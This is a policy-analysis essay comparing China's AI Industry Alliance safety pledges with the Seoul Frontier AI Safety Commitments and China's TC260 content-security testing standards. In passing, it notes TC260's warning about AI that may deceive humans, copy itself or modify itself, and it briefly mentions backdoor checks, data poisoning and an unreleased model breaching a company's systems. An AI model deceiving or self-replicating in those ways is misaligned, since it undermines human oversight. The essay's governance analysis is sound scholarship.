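# Whether Chinese AI companies' safety commitments come from Western frameworks or from domestic sources

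## The Chinese documents, the Western templates and the competing explanations

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). This voluntary pledge has six points, which cover safety teams, model testing, data, infrastructure, transparency and research. Seven months earlier, sixteen developers, most of them North American or European, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among them.

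The two texts overlap a good deal. In both, companies promise to attack their own models to find faults (red-teaming), to tell the public what the models can and cannot do, and to study the risks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found "sometimes identical language" in them. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), he argued that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese pledge directly. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, calls the convergence imagined and interprets the pledge in the context of China's own system of information control.

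Where the commitments come from affects what they mean. If Chinese companies adapted the Seoul text, a promise to red-team a model probably means about what it means in London or San Francisco, but the same wording may commit a company to checking that its chatbot gives approved answers about Taiwan if it came from Chinese regulation.

### The Chinese institutions

Two lines of authority run through the Chinese documents. One starts at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees a think tank called the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) estimates that CAICT has perhaps the largest public output on AI governance of any think tank in China. CAICT also runs the secretariat of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry consortium guided by MIIT. CAICT drafted the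 December 2024 commitments and the AIIA issued them. Singer points out that Chinese industry initiatives usually stay close to government priorities, and he thinks the ministry's implicit backing gives this one particular weight.

The other line starts at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which according to the China Media Project sits directly under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department. The CAC decides whether developers may release a chatbot to the Chinese public. Rules of July 2023 require them to register the product, a procedure Concordia AI compares to licensing. The developer tests the model against a bank of questions covering risks that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, sets out in a technical document. Regulators get access before launch to verify the results, and both the provincial and the national cyberspace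 authorities must approve. In 2024, 238 systems passed, bringing the total to 302.

A company such as DeepSeek deals with both lines. Signing an AIIA pledge is voluntary and registering with the CAC is not.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, is one of a few newer bodies that matter for the later documents. It wrote a framework for frontier risks with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. Another is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which dates from 2025. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) treat its arrival as a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China.

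### The documents in order

- **July 2023:** China's interim measures on generative AI oblige developers of public chatbots and image generators to register them.
- **September 2023:** Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **February 2024:** TC260 publishes its technical document on assessing generative AI.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen developers sign the Seoul commitments.
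- **July 2024:** The Communist Party's Third Plenum calls for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI".
- **September 2024:** TC260 publishes its AI Safety Governance Framework.
- **December 2024:** The AIIA announces the December 2024 commitments.
- **March 2025:** The CAC releases standards for generative AI, in force from November.
- **July 2025:** A seven-point revision, the July 2025 commitments framework, appears at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.
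- **2025:** Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI publish their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework.
- **December 2026:** DeepSeek publishes a summary of its policy on systemic risk.

The July 2025 revision came out under CnAISDA and put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. DeepSeek's policy is far more detailed than either pledge and covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, as Liu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy also refers to red-line categories from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. So by 2026 a Chinese company could pick up an idea of Western origin from a Chinese document.

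### Anquan

Most of these titles contain the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". English speakers in the field tend to use "safety" for harm that a system causes and "security" for protection from attackers, so a translator has to make a distinction that a Chinese author can leave open. The English version of the December 2024 commitments has "safety" in its title, "safety and security risk management mechanisms" in its first point and "security" alone in its discussion of training data. Official usage also varies. Concordia AI noted that the English translation of the Third Plenum's decision used "safety" for AI, where translators of some earlier documents had used "security".

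Besides being hard to translate, *anquan* covers quite different concerns. In TC260's technical document of February 2024, these include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial violations. In the same committee's framework of September 2024, they include biological and cyber misuse and loss of human control over AI. Chinese regulators have long pursued content security, which means keeping illegal or politically harmful material out of what online services publish. Readers of a Chinese pledge that promises "safety testing" can't tell from the word alone which of these concerns the signatories had in mind.

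### The responsible-scaling template

By 2024 Western developers had their own template, the frontier safety framework. This is a published policy in which a developer names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and says what it will do when a model reaches one. The first frameworks date from late 2023, when Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework and the research organisation METR published a primer on the idea, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). That paper comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. More than a dozen companies wrote frameworks after signing the Seoul commitments.

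The Forum calls the structure "if-then". If tests find a certain capability, then the developer applies certain safeguards or stops. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how this works for cyberattacks.

OpenAI begins by choosing which capabilities to list. It includes cybersecurity because it sees a plausible way for a model with hacking skills to cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The capability must also be measurable, and the harm must be something nobody could cause with older tools and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

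OpenAI then tests its models during development and before release, and tries to find the full extent of their capabilities. It compares the results with two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit large-scale hacking, for example by attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish on its own. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

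At the High threshold, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and tighter security during development. At the Critical threshold, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet that level.

OpenAI reached the top threshold in 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, it announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had just breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave both as reasons for slowing down, and it paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for the release. In practice,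 the halt was temporary and partial, and OpenAI itself judged when it could resume. The company was by then rewriting the framework, most of which dated to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic has loosened its version of the template. In May 2025 it still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic's argument, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises it, was that some promises make sense only if other companies match them, since a developer that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps a table of capability thresholds but splits the responses into two columns.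 One holds what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The other holds what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to those measures unilaterally. (It delayed the training of its newest model over safety concerns in November 2026 all the same, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).)

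This complicates comparison of the texts, because Chinese authors writing in 2024 and 2026 had different Western models available. A Chinese document without a promise to stop would have differed clearly from Anthropic's policy in 2024, but not in 2026.

### The Seoul commitments

China signed the first international declaration on AI safety, which Britain led at Bletchley in November 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced commitments by the companies themselves, which turned the template into a joint promise. According to Singer, the organisers wanted Chinese signatures and approached Chinese companies beforehand. Singer does not attribute the poor result to a lack of interest. Chinese officials, academics and leading companies did attend in person, as the UK government noted in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*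 (2024). More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the commitments (2024).

The text, which AI policy researchers can read in full in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has two layers. Its opening lists eight things that the signatories accept as current best practice:

- red-team their models, inside and outside the company, for severe and novel threats
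- work toward sharing information
- protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from hackers and insiders
- give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images
- publish what their systems can do, their limits and their appropriate uses
- give priority to research on societal risks
- build systems that help with the world's greatest challenges

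None of this needs a threshold. A company could do all eight and never decide what would make it stop.

The numbered commitments follow, under three outcomes. Outcome 1 contains the responsible-scaling template. Signatories promise to assess risks across a model's life, set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless they reduce it, explain how they will stay below the thresholds, and decide in advance what they will do if a model crosses one. "In the extreme", they will not develop or deploy the model at all. They should set the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. Under Outcome 2, accountability, companies assign roles, responsibilities and resources for keeping the promises. Under Outcome 3, transparency, they report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, share more sensitive details with their governments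 or other trusted bodies, and explain what part outsiders play in checking.

The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The signatories also promised to publish their own safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but thought regulation would have to back it up.

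Someone borrowing from this text could adopt the opening list, which requires fairly little, and leave out Outcome 1. So it matters which part of the text a Chinese phrase resembles, as well as how closely.

### The explanations and what each predicts

The simplest explanation is that the Chinese drafters adapted the Seoul text or the company frameworks behind it. Singer holds this view, and AI Frontiers likewise finds that the Chinese commitments "closely mirror" Seoul. Adaptation would rarely mean plain copying. More likely, the drafters borrowed selectively, keeping some parts and dropping or replacing others to suit domestic aims.

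The pledge has three possible domestic sources. It may restate the content-security rules that companies already follow to register their chatbots, which is close to the China Media Project's reading. It may continue the practice of self-discipline pacts (自律公约), voluntary codes that state-guided industry associations in China draft for their members; the AIIA had produced one for AI by 2020. Or it may carry out instructions from the Party leadership, such as the Third Plenum's call for oversight. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese AI policy since 2017 as a cycle between control and growth. On this account, the pledge would reflect whichever aim had priority when CAICT drafted it.

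Chinese companies could have invented similar commitments independently. Companies that release similar models face similar hazards, and their engineers may choose similar tools. The Frontier Model Forum traces parts of the Western frameworks to older practices in nuclear energy, finance and national security, and Chinese authors could draw on the same practices.

The last explanation is signalling, in which a company or ministry may publish a commitment mainly to change what foreigners believe about it. The preamble to the December 2024 commitments calls such pledges "key to earning the trust of the global community", and the text came out in English as well as Chinese.

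Most of these explanations can be true together because they answer different questions. Adaptation concerns where the wording came from, signalling concerns why anyone published it, and the domestic accounts mostly concern who wanted a pledge and what the signatories take it to require. CAICT staff could easily have taken phrases from the Seoul commitments, put them into the form of a self-discipline pact because the Party had just asked for oversight, and released an English version for foreign readers. Only adaptation and independent invention exclude each other, and only for the same clause, since a pledge could contain some clauses that were adapted and others that were invented independently.

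They do lead one to expect different things:

| Explanation | Shared wording | Omissions | Timing | Channels | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Distinctive phrases from Seoul | Parts that clash with domestic aims | Soon after Seoul | Drafters who knew the Seoul text | Companies move toward frontier safety frameworks |
| Content-security rules | Terms from TC260 documents | Catastrophic thresholds | In step with the rules since 2023 | CAC, TC260 and companies that help write standards | Tests mostly look for forbidden content |
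| Self-discipline pacts | Form and phrases of earlier pacts | Penalties and deadlines | Ahead of binding rules | AIIA and CAICT | Regulation takes over the pledge's contents |
| Party and state directives | Official slogans | Anything the leadership has not endorsed | Soon after a directive | Ministry to think tank to companies | Effort follows official priorities |
| Independent invention | Same measures in different words | No relation to any foreign text | Before Seoul as easily as after | None needed | Companies act on risks they find themselves |
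| Signalling | Vocabulary that foreigners recognise | Costly or checkable promises | Close to summits and conferences | Summits, diplomats, English releases | Publicity, little change inside |

Of these columns, timing does little to separate the explanations for the December 2024 commitments, because the Seoul summit, the Third Plenum and TC260's framework all came in the seven months before. Shared wording is the best way to tell adaptation from independent invention, provided the phrase is unusual. Any company might think of testing a model before release, but two groups of drafters are unlikely to independently choose the same odd phrase, or list the same eight practices in the same order.

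Omissions are harder to interpret. The absence of a red line (a level of risk that the signatories declare intolerable) would fit the content-security account, signalling, or adaptation by drafters who were worried about growth. Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive when it wanted to show that it was embracing AI. Conduct after signing is probably the best test of signalling, but it needs a fair comparison. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its promise to pause within three years, and few people would conclude that the promise had been for show from the start.

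## The case that the pledges were adapted from the Seoul commitments

Singer made the case for adaptation in late January 2025, two weeks before the third AI summit, in Paris. He hoped more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments there and took the December 2024 commitments as a sign that they might.

Singer's main evidence is the similarity between the two texts. Besides the shared promises on red-teaming, transparency and research, both documents are presented as industry self-regulation, and companies in both promise to set up internal structures for safety and to use their models on global problems. A Chinese drafter could have thought of any one of these independently, so Singer's inference depends on finding them together, sometimes in the same words. He cites no drafts or drafters, and concludes cautiously that the overlap gives "good reasons to believe" that the Seoul commitments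 directly inspired the Chinese text.

The dates and contacts are consistent with adaptation. CAICT had seven months to study the Seoul text. Some Chinese companies may have known of it earlier, because the organisers approached them before the summit. Singer does not name the companies or say whether they received a draft. Zhipu, the one that signed, ranked third in China among suppliers of language models to businesses. It is also on the China AI Industry Alliance's list of first signatories, so at least one of the seventeen had accepted the Seoul text before it signed the Chinese one.

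If the pledges are so alike, though, why did the other companies pass over the first and sign the second?

### A domestic version first

Singer explains this by the need for legitimacy. He argues that a basic idea in any area of Chinese policy lasts only if people can trace it to distinctively Chinese roots. So before China converges with an international effort, it often launches a domestic project worded in what he calls "Party-speak". On this account, the December 2024 commitments brought China closer to the Seoul commitments, and presenting them as Chinese made that possible.

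Singer's precedent is from autumn 2023. That October, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, China's own statement of how the world should govern AI. Two weeks later, China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Computer Weekly reported that all 28 governments present made a non-binding promise in it to cooperate more closely on AI risks. According to Singer, China regards the two texts as complementary and often praises Bletchley. Because China already had its own document, its diplomats could sign a British-led one without appearing to follow Britain.

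The precedent supports only part of the argument. It shows China issuing a domestic text before joining a foreign one, but the initiative's wording need not have come from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had not yet adopted. The pledges, however, followed the foreign text, and Singer expected the joining to come later.

China's AI safety institute, CnAISDA, is a closer parallel. Britain, the United States and other countries had already created such institutes and linked them in a network that did not at first include China. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), China positioned CnAISDA to "take a seat at the table". The foreign model clearly came first, and the Chinese founders changed it. They put "development" beside "safety" in the name. They also assembled existing institutions under one umbrella, much as Canada and France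 had done, instead of setting up a new agency like Britain and the United States.

By October 2025, Singer was describing the process in milder terms. In an article for AI Frontiers, he, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest wrote that Chinese developers and researchers had begun "adapting some governance measures pioneered abroad", and called the wider process "organic diffusion of best practices through locally grown institutions". In the January account, the state makes convergence easier by giving a foreign idea a Chinese form. The October account is easier to believe because it requires no state plan, only people who read each other's work and share some worries. But it is also harder to distinguish from independent invention, because "shared technical concerns", which the three also mention, could lead two groups to similar measures without either copying the other.

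In its review of 2024, Beijing-based Concordia AI noted the resemblance but drew no conclusion about its origin. It wrote that the Chinese commitments "notably align with international priorities" in their section on frontier research.

### What CAICT knew about Seoul

The closest thing to testimony is a blue book that CAICT published in January 2026, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. It states that CAICT drafted the commitments and released them through the AIIA. The same paragraph describes the Seoul commitments, which it credits to Britain's AI safety institute. The next paragraph discusses the responsible scaling policies and frontier safety frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum has promoted, as well as METR, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and has tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

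So CAICT knew the Western template well by 2026, but its researchers do not connect that template with their own pledge. They put the Chinese commitments before the Seoul ones, although the Seoul text is older, and a reader with no other source would have no reason to suspect a relationship.

The blue book's preface describes the framework for companies as grounded in domestic industry practice (立足本土产业实践). The phrase refers to the 2026 framework, not the 2024 commitments, so it doesn't deny that the pledge had foreign sources. But the framework is a good test of Singer's idea about labels because it has footnotes. CAICT uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as its example of how a developer should decide which frontier risks it can accept. On how to organise a safety team, it describes Microsoft and IBM at some length, then adds that Tencent and Alibaba have such teams too. Other examples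 come from China Mobile and other Chinese companies. The framework therefore draws on both foreign and domestic practice, but the preface mentions only the domestic part. This is better evidence for Singer's account than Bletchley is, because anyone can check the foreign material under the Chinese label.

An obvious weakness is the date. What CAICT knew in January 2026 does not show what its staff used in 2024.

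An older CAICT report on risk governance, *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), largely closes that gap. The institute's AI researchers published it in December 2024, the month of the pledge. Its short account of the Seoul commitments covers both the "risk thresholds" (风险阈值) and the promise to stop. Some of its figures date from November and December 2024, so CAICT was still working on it at about the time the AIIA announced the pledge.

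The study also advises China to follow the global AI safety summits and to help make different countries' governance frameworks work together. It argues that industry bodies should do more of this work, because AI products cross borders and national regulators cannot easily follow them. An industry alliance that accepted this advice would have had good reason to write a pledge that foreigners could recognise.

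The titles are also a small clue that the Chinese pledge was adapted from the Seoul text. CAICT translates the Seoul title as 前沿人工智能安全承诺, and the Chinese pledge is called 人工智能安全承诺, which is the same title without the word for "frontier" (前沿). The AIIA's earlier code was a *gongyue* (公约), or pact, whereas this one is a *chengnuo* (承诺), or commitment. The change of word is weak evidence, however, because *chengnuo* is an ordinary word and CAICT also uses it for the voluntary promises that American companies made to the White House.

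Those American promises complicate the case, because a Chinese promise to test models before release could have come from them as easily as from Seoul. CAICT's risk study describes the American promises too, as pledges to test models strictly before release and to share experience of managing risk. CAICT's *人工智能发展报告* (2024), published the same month, discusses the European Union's AI Pact, a set of voluntary commitments that more than a hundred organisations had joined in September, but omits the Seoul companies' pledge. The drafters therefore had at least three sets of foreign commitments to draw on. Given the CAICT reports, they very likely knew of Western pledges, but it is much less certain that they worked from the Seoul one.

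### How well the argument holds up

No early drafts, minutes or drafter's recollections are public, so Singer's claim remains an inference. The best reply is that borrowing between voluntary codes rarely leaves better evidence, so the case has to rely on the drafters' access to the Seoul commitments and the resemblance between the two texts. Zhipu's signature and CAICT's own study now document the access well, and the rest of the case depends on the resemblance.

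According to Singer, the companies were reluctant to sign in Seoul because they wanted a Chinese pledge. They may instead have objected to the contents of the Seoul commitments, especially the red-line thresholds, which the Chinese text lacks. That would also explain why they refused in May and signed in December. Both explanations could be true, in which case the Chinese pledge borrowed selectively from Seoul. CAICT's study makes this more plausible because it shows that the institute understood the thresholds and the promise to pause. If its drafters did work from the Seoul text, they left those parts out knowingly.

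The most serious problem is that Singer's account of labels is compatible with almost any evidence. If CAICT had cited Seoul, that would show borrowing. CAICT cited nothing foreign and spoke of self-discipline and "high-quality development", but under Singer's account this is also how borrowing looks in China. A document with domestic origins would use the same language and also cite nothing foreign.

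A defender can fairly answer that Singer infers borrowing from the wording and the dates, and uses the label "Party-speak" only to explain why the drafters did not acknowledge a source. But then the absence of an acknowledgement should not count as evidence for or against borrowing.

A better answer is that the theory can be tested. If China launches domestic versions as a step toward convergence, the domestic and international texts should become more alike, or more companies should sign both.

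The texts of the commitments changed roughly as one would expect from Singer's account, with more foreign content under a more Chinese name. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, led the release of the July 2025 framework, which added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks, according to the Chinese site Secrss (2025). The new title included the word "China", and the announcement promised to contribute "Chinese wisdom" to global governance.

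Most of the seventeen companies that signed the Chinese pledges in December 2024 had not joined the Seoul commitments by September 2025. CAICT counted 20 Seoul signatories that month, up from 16 at the summit, so even if all four newcomers were Chinese, at least twelve of the seventeen had not signed. Singer had presented further signatures as a possibility, not a forecast, and the summits were also changing, with France replacing "safety" with "action" in the name of its meeting. Still, China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after launching its own initiative, while most of these companies had not signed the Seoul text after nine months.

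A Chinese draft from before May 2024 with the same clauses would refute the argument. None has come to light, but some of the AIIA's related work does predate Seoul. CAICT says it set up a safety governance committee and published an AI risk management system through the alliance in December 2023, then launched a safety benchmark for large models in April 2024. The Seoul commitments could have supplied the idea of a joint company pledge and some of its wording, but the people who wrote the Chinese version were already working on much of its content, including risk management and testing.

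## The case that they grew out of China's content-security rules

When the seventeen companies signed the December 2024 commitments, Chinese rules already required any of them that offered a chatbot to the Chinese public to test it, screen its training data and tell users about its limits. The pledge contains much the same promises, so CAICT may not have needed the Seoul commitments to think of them.

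### Launching a chatbot in China

Three sets of rules apply to a chatbot, and regulators designed the first two for other products. The first, in force since March 2022, covers the algorithms that recommend videos, news and goods. Singer and Sheehan trace it to a fear that personalised feeds would displace the stories officials wanted at the top. The second, in force since January 2023, covers synthetic media such as deepfakes and requires companies to label what their systems generate.

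Both require certain companies to file their algorithms with the government. According to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), this applies to services that have "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise society (具有舆论属性或社会动员能力). The wording, which regulators still use for generative AI, gives a fair idea of what worried them.

The third set is the July 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. An earlier draft would have required developers to ensure the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars proposed changes, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version was softer. The CAC was listed first among the seven agencies that issued it, but CAICT's parent ministry was also one of them.

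Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a company launching a chatbot makes two filings, one for the algorithm with the central CAC and one for the generative service with the provincial office. The second must include a safety assessment, which Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, describes TC260's February 2024 technical document as the standard for that assessment.

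Companies that only build an application on someone else's filed model register with the local office, which is a lighter procedure than filing. Whether they file or register, companies must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

The number of filed services has roughly quadrupled since the pledge. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had been filed, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The total was 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 services filed and 955 applications registered by 31 October 2026.

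### What the standard measures

The technical document is TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known by its number, TC260-003. An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information
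- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or health
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or leaking trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation and breaches of privacy
- two failures of accuracy or reliability, which matter mainly in services such as medical information and automatic control

TC260 calls the first four groups, 29 risks in all, "illegal and unhealthy information". A developer must check each source of training data before and after collecting the data, and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is such information. The developer then filters the remaining data and samples the whole training set.

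The company tests the finished model with its own bank of at least 2,000 questions, which it updates monthly. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, but only 20 on each of the other 14. The company also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each to test refusals, one with questions the model should decline and one with questions it should answer even though they touch on sensitive subjects.

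| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Whole training set, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Whole training set, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to test questions, judged separately by people, keywords and a classifier | 1,000 questions each | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
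| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since replaced the technical document. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published it in April 2025, under a title beginning *Cybersecurity Technology*, and it took effect that November. It has the same 31 risks and pass marks. The 5% limit for data sources and the 90% pass mark for answers are in the main text, while the question banks and most other figures have moved to an appendix of reference methods.

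The new standard also requires developers to check models regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and sets rules for models that run on a user's own device. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures while companies are competing so hard and updating their models so fast.

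### One chatbot through the tests

Suppose a company has collected 50 million documents to train a general chatbot under the 2024 rules. One source is a web forum. Staff sample 1,000 of its posts and find that 60, or 6%, are illegal or unhealthy, so the company drops the forum.

It then tests the remaining data, which for simplicity we assume is still 50 million documents. People read 4,000 of them and find problems in 120, so 97% pass. Software scans 5 million and flags 90,000, so 98.2% pass. Both rates are high enough.

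The next step is to check the model's answers. Reviewers ask it 1,000 questions and find 70 bad answers. The keyword check flags 50 and the classifier flags 60. The model passes all three checks because each allows up to 100 bad answers.

The pass mark applies to the sample as a whole. If the bank has 2,000 questions and 50 of them concern separatism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of those. The model could answer all 25 badly and still score above 90% if it did well on the rest. The regulators' own tests would probably catch such a model. Singer and Sheehan report that specialised CAC teams have audited companies and focused strongly on politically sensitive questions.

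The chatbot also refuses 288 of the 300 questions that it should refuse, or 96%, which is a pass. But it refuses 24 of the 300 that it should answer, or 8%, and the limit is 5%. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so the company has to train the model to give acceptable answers to political questions rather than decline them all.

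If the company can't fix this before it files, it must state in its report that the model does not conform, explain why, and describe how it will meet the requirement later. The company's legal representative signs the report, along with the people in charge of the safety assessment and its legal section.

### Deception and self-replication

One sentence in the general provisions of TC260-003 goes well beyond content. In it, TC260 tells developers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. The sentence also covers the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

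TC260 published this text, which discusses loss of control, three months before the Seoul summit. At least nine of the seventeen later signatories of the Chinese pledge, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, were listed as drafters, either directly or through affiliates. This weakens any argument that concerns about loss of control could only have entered the pledge from Seoul.

However, the assessment does not enforce the sentence, because the sentence is in chapter 4 of the document and the assessment covers chapters 5 to 8. None of the 31 risks mentions deception, self-replication or weapons of this kind, so a company could build a complete question bank with no questions about them.

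The 2025 standard also omits the sentence. TC260 may have left the subject to its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covered loss of control by then, but a company that follows only the current filing standard no longer finds even a warning about it.

### The argument from existing duties

No analyst seems to have made the full argument that the pledge restates these rules. Colville comes closest when he places the pledge within China's system of information control. Singer and Sheehan supply a useful premise, that "AI safety" in China had largely meant content control until late 2022. The rest of the argument has to come from the documents.

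The case is strongest on testing and disclosure. In the China AI Industry Alliance text, companies promise to test models "prior to their release or update". To file a chatbot, they already had to submit test results before launch, and TC260-003 required them to have a procedure for retesting after important updates. The signatories also promise to disclose a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limits through documents such as service agreements. TC260-003 already required them to disclose suitable uses and limitations, and lists the service agreement as one place to put the limitations. The Seoul commitments contain a similar promise but do not mention service agreements. This slightly favours a domestic source, although a service agreement is an obvious place for any company to put a warning.

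The promises on training data fit less well. Under TC260-003, companies check the data for illegal content, copyright problems and personal information they have no permission to use. In the pledge, they promise to detect data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading material in the training data, and to encrypt business data and control access to it. The standard's sampling tests would miss poisoned data unless it was also illegal or unhealthy. If this part of the pledge has a domestic source, it is more likely to be China's rules on data security than its rules on content. It probably did not come from Seoul either, since Singer found the Chinese requirements on data more comprehensive than Seoul's.

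The overlap between the signatories and the standard's drafters gives the argument some support. Four more signatories or their affiliates, including DeepSeek and 360, joined the drafting list for the 2025 standard. This means thirteen of the seventeen signatories helped draft at least one version, directly or through an affiliate. Only Tencent, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm and Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business) appear on neither list. Most signatories therefore knew the filing tests from helping to write them as well as from applying.

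But CAICT, which drafted the pledge, is on neither list. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which is under the same ministry, led the drafting of both standards. CAICT must still have known the rules. It is the secretariat of the AIIA, the alliance that issued the pledge, and the two were already running a safety benchmark that tested models for content security, data security and ethics. Concordia AI found that the alliance's benchmarks mostly covered typical content-security concerns, plus a few newer subjects such as hostility to humanity and hazardous chemicals.

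Companies may have volunteered to do what the law already required because the promise involved little extra work and could still earn them some trust. The ministry also stood to benefit, because the CAC controls filing and an industry pledge gave CAICT and the AIIA their own role in AI safety.

But the pledge also covers more than the rules do, so "restates" is too strong a word. The filing rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. The signatories promise, without that limit, to manage risks throughout the development and deployment of AI, so the pledge also covers a model that a company uses only in its own factories.

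The wording is a bigger problem for this account. If CAICT had worked from the content rules, the pledge would probably contain some of their language, but it doesn't mention core socialist values, illegal and unhealthy information or public opinion. The closest phrase is in the Chinese version of CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which kept the pledge's data clause. Companies promise there that models will not "illegally output" (非法输出) trade secrets, private information or documents that users have uploaded, so the clause is about data leaks.

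A defender of this account could reply that the companies left out political content because the law already covered it and foreign readers would not have liked it. That is plausible, but then the wording is no longer evidence that the commitments came from the content rules. The account is more convincing about what the companies would do after signing. A company that promises "safety testing" (安全测试) and already has 2,000 questions, a classifier and staff trained to judge the answers will probably start with those.

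### What content rules do not explain

The word "red-teaming" appears in the pledge but not in TC260-003, and it describes a different kind of test. In TC260-003's question-bank tests, the company knows the questions beforehand and measures how often the model answers badly. A red team acts like an attacker, changing its approach until something fails. One serious failure can matter a great deal in red-teaming, whereas TC260-003 allows up to a tenth of the sampled answers to be bad. That limit may be tolerable for occasional insults, but it would make no sense for instructions on making a nerve agent.

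The practices overlap to some extent. In the 2024 tests, some questions are designed to draw illegal content out of the model. The 2025 standard goes further, suggesting a bank of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs" and requiring developers to guard against adversarial attacks. But it still does not use the term "red-teaming", and it came out after the pledge. The term therefore very likely came from abroad, either directly or through Chinese engineers who already used it. The earlier American promises are again a possible source, because the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) includes "internal and external red-teaming" for biological, cyber and other risks.

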